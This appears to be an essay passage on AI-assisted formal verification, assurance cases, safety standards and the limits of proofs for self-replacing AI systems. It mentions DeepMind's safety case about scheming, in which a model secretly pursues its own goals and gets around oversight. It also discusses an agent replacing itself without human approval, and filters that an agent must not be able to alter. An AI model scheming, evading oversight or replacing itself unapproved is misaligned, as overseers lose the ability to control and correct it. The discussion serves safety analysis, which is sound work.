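
Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on many generated inputs, though it cannot cover every input.

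Claude turned the existing tests into specifications. For example, it turned a test that runs an image decoder on many files into the claim that the decoder never crashes with a memory error on any file up to a set size. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a program hands data to a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on whether the compiler translated the source code correctly.

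The work also exposed bugs that testers had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

Nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI model has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, the specification and the model of the machine. The libraries' proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor under a modelled version of Linux, so they do not cover two threads that change the same data at once.

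Comparing 123 libraries with one kernel exaggerates how much the work of verification has fallen, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification requires, while the library proofs cover only certain kinds of failure. Theorem offers a more direct comparison. It used AI to produce a verified translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq into the proof language Lean. People spent about two days on it, and the company estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years, or about 350 times as long.

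Practice has also changed quickly. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software. By November, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) said that AI had made formal verification mainstream. The critics were wrong about how fast AI would reduce the labour of proof.

#### Choosing the right theorem

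In each of these projects, somebody had already supplied most of the theorem, but no library contains a statement of what it means to handle somebody's mailbox well. The OSS-Fuzz tests showed which failures to rule out, and the textbook contained its own statements. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents wrote a complete machine-checked proof in a little under two weeks, and a program confirmed that the theorem they had proved matched the statement already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

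Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but their example supports the point. Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say such a run does not show that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that the AI wrote. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a similar experience in cryptography, where Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own and it was harder to get right the definitions they rely on.

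A correct proof can also fail to cover software that the program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a programmer tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that runs Lean programs. The proof depended on the runtime being correct but did not verify it.

Part of the critics' objection therefore still holds. Now that proofs are easier to produce, it is practical to verify the email agent's mail program, file permissions and command filter, which removes many routes for attackers. But these proofs do not provide a definition of "confidential" or a model of how a recipient will react, and a fully verified mail program will still deliver a fraudulent message. Hatfield-Dodds takes much the same view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcoming AI-built verified software but denying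 that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

### Assurance cases and what regulators accept

Because proofs depend so heavily on assumptions, engineers collect all their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each assumption in a proof becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the warehouse robot | Possible evidence |
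|---|---|
| It never touches a person while moving, if the model is correct | A machine-checked proof |
| Its brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² | Regular brake tests with a full load |
| The distance estimate is accurate to 0.3 m | Measurements in the aisles where it will work |
| Nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s nearby | Site rules and records of how people move |
| The installed software matches the model | A proof about the code, or a review and tests |

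*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists checks for reviewers of formal evidence, including whether the proof is sound, whether the tool that produced it is trustworthy and whether the verified model corresponds to the actual system. Where data are incomplete, an assurance case may also use structured expert judgement. Zheng and colleagues warn against merging different kinds of evidence into one confidence score, because a proof and a test record become invalid for different reasons.

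Aviation authorities already accept proofs about ordinary software. DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some tests. But DO-178C expects developers to trace requirements to the code that implements them, and no single weight in a neural network implements a requirement. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint approach to machine learning in aviation since 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that stop learning before approval.

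For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components and calls for an argument, with evidence, that those components are safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, centres on a safety case and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer.

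A proof about a neural network is hard to fit into a safety case. Khlaaf and Ryan question which safety claim a proof of local robustness could support, since nobody can list all the images a car's camera will capture. Proofs about the collision-avoidance networks are easier to fit in, because those networks have few inputs with known ranges, and a verifier can cover the full ranges.

#### Safety cases from AI developers

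AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about general models. Google DeepMind wrote one about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. The argument relies on tests of whether a model can get around oversight and reason about its own situation. According to the argument, a model without these abilities cannot do serious harm by scheming. Developers have to make such an argument again for each more capable model.

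*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether another company could build on DeepMind's argument about scheming. A team of four played out a scenario in which RobotCorp, an imaginary robot maker, wants to use a frontier model and treat DeepMind's argument as the safety case for a bought-in component. Manufacturers routinely rely on suppliers' safety cases for parts such as sensors, and add safeguards where those cases fall short. DeepMind's argument covers only harm from scheming, so RobotCorp would also need evidence about ordinary mistakes, such as picking up the wrong bottle, which depend on its own robot.

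In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Nobody has a formula for how much more capable a model can become before that conclusion fails. In a braking proof, by contrast, the theorem includes the robot's speed and brakes, so engineers can recalculate the safe distance when either changes.

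The two fields also differ in who decides whether the evidence is good enough. An airline cannot fly a new type of airliner until an aviation authority has certified it, and the authority can withhold the certificate if it finds the maker's assurance case inadequate. AI developers mostly judge their own cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

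### What an update does to a guarantee

Retraining changes a network's weights, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies. In the earlier two-neuron example, the output was h₁ + h₂ and the verifier proved that it never exceeds 1.5. If retraining changes the output to h₁ + 1.6h₂, the inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 give 1.6. A verifier can recheck a small network in seconds, but repeating road tests or gathering other statistical evidence again takes much more work.

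Contracts limit how much engineers have to redo when they replace a component. If they install a new camera network, they must measure its accuracy. If it is accurate to 0.4 metres instead of 0.3, it still meets the planner's 0.5-metre assumption, and the engineers can keep the planner's proof. At 0.6 metres, it violates the assumption and the argument fails. Zheng and colleagues hope this approach will let developers replace a foundation model without recertifying the whole machine.

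The proof for a runtime filter often still holds after any change to the network, because it assumes nothing about the network. The filter that limits the email agent to 20 messages an hour works equally well with a new model. But if the update also lets the agent post in a chat program, those posts bypass the mail filter. The proof is still correct, but it no longer covers every message the agent can send. Developers therefore have to check updates to the agent's tools as carefully as updates to its weights. After retraining, engineers may also need to retest thresholds they set by testing, such as how uncertain a camera estimate may be before the robot stops.

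Proofs also need maintenance when the tools change. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a program with a seven-year-old proof. The code was unchanged and still correct, but a newer version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete this one. Ochem, who works for a company that sells such tools, estimated that the repair would take several days and gave it to an AI agent.

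### Systems that rewrite themselves

AI systems already help to build their successors. According to a list by Calvin that Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. People still decide which model to release. If a system could replace itself without human approval, its developers might want it to prove first that the replacement is safe. Russell and colleagues note that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way of doing this.

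Let T be the formal system in which the agent writes its proofs. Suppose the agent's replacement will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The agent cannot examine those actions one by one, since the replacement has not chosen them yet. It therefore needs the general principle that if T proves a statement P, then P is true.

When P is the false statement 0 = 1, the principle "if T proves P, then P" is equivalent to T being consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows more generally that T can prove the principle for a statement P only if it can already prove P. The agent would therefore have to prove every future action safe in advance, which leaves the replacement with nothing to decide.

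The agent could reason in a stronger system that adds the principle for T as an assumption, and then approve a replacement that reasons in T. But each replacement would have to reason in a weaker system than the agent it replaces. If T is the first level in a series of such systems, an agent that starts at the fifth level can be followed by only four replacements approved this way.

This limit would also apply to a hand-written program that approved its successors by proof, so it isn't specific to learning. Many useful proofs remain possible. The agent can prove that a new braking program keeps enough distance, because that depends on the program and the brakes, not on whether the program's own reasoning is sound. Developers can also send every replacement's commands through the same filter. They then need to prove that no replacement can alter the filter, which a kernel such as seL4 can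 enforce by denying the agent write access to the filter's memory.
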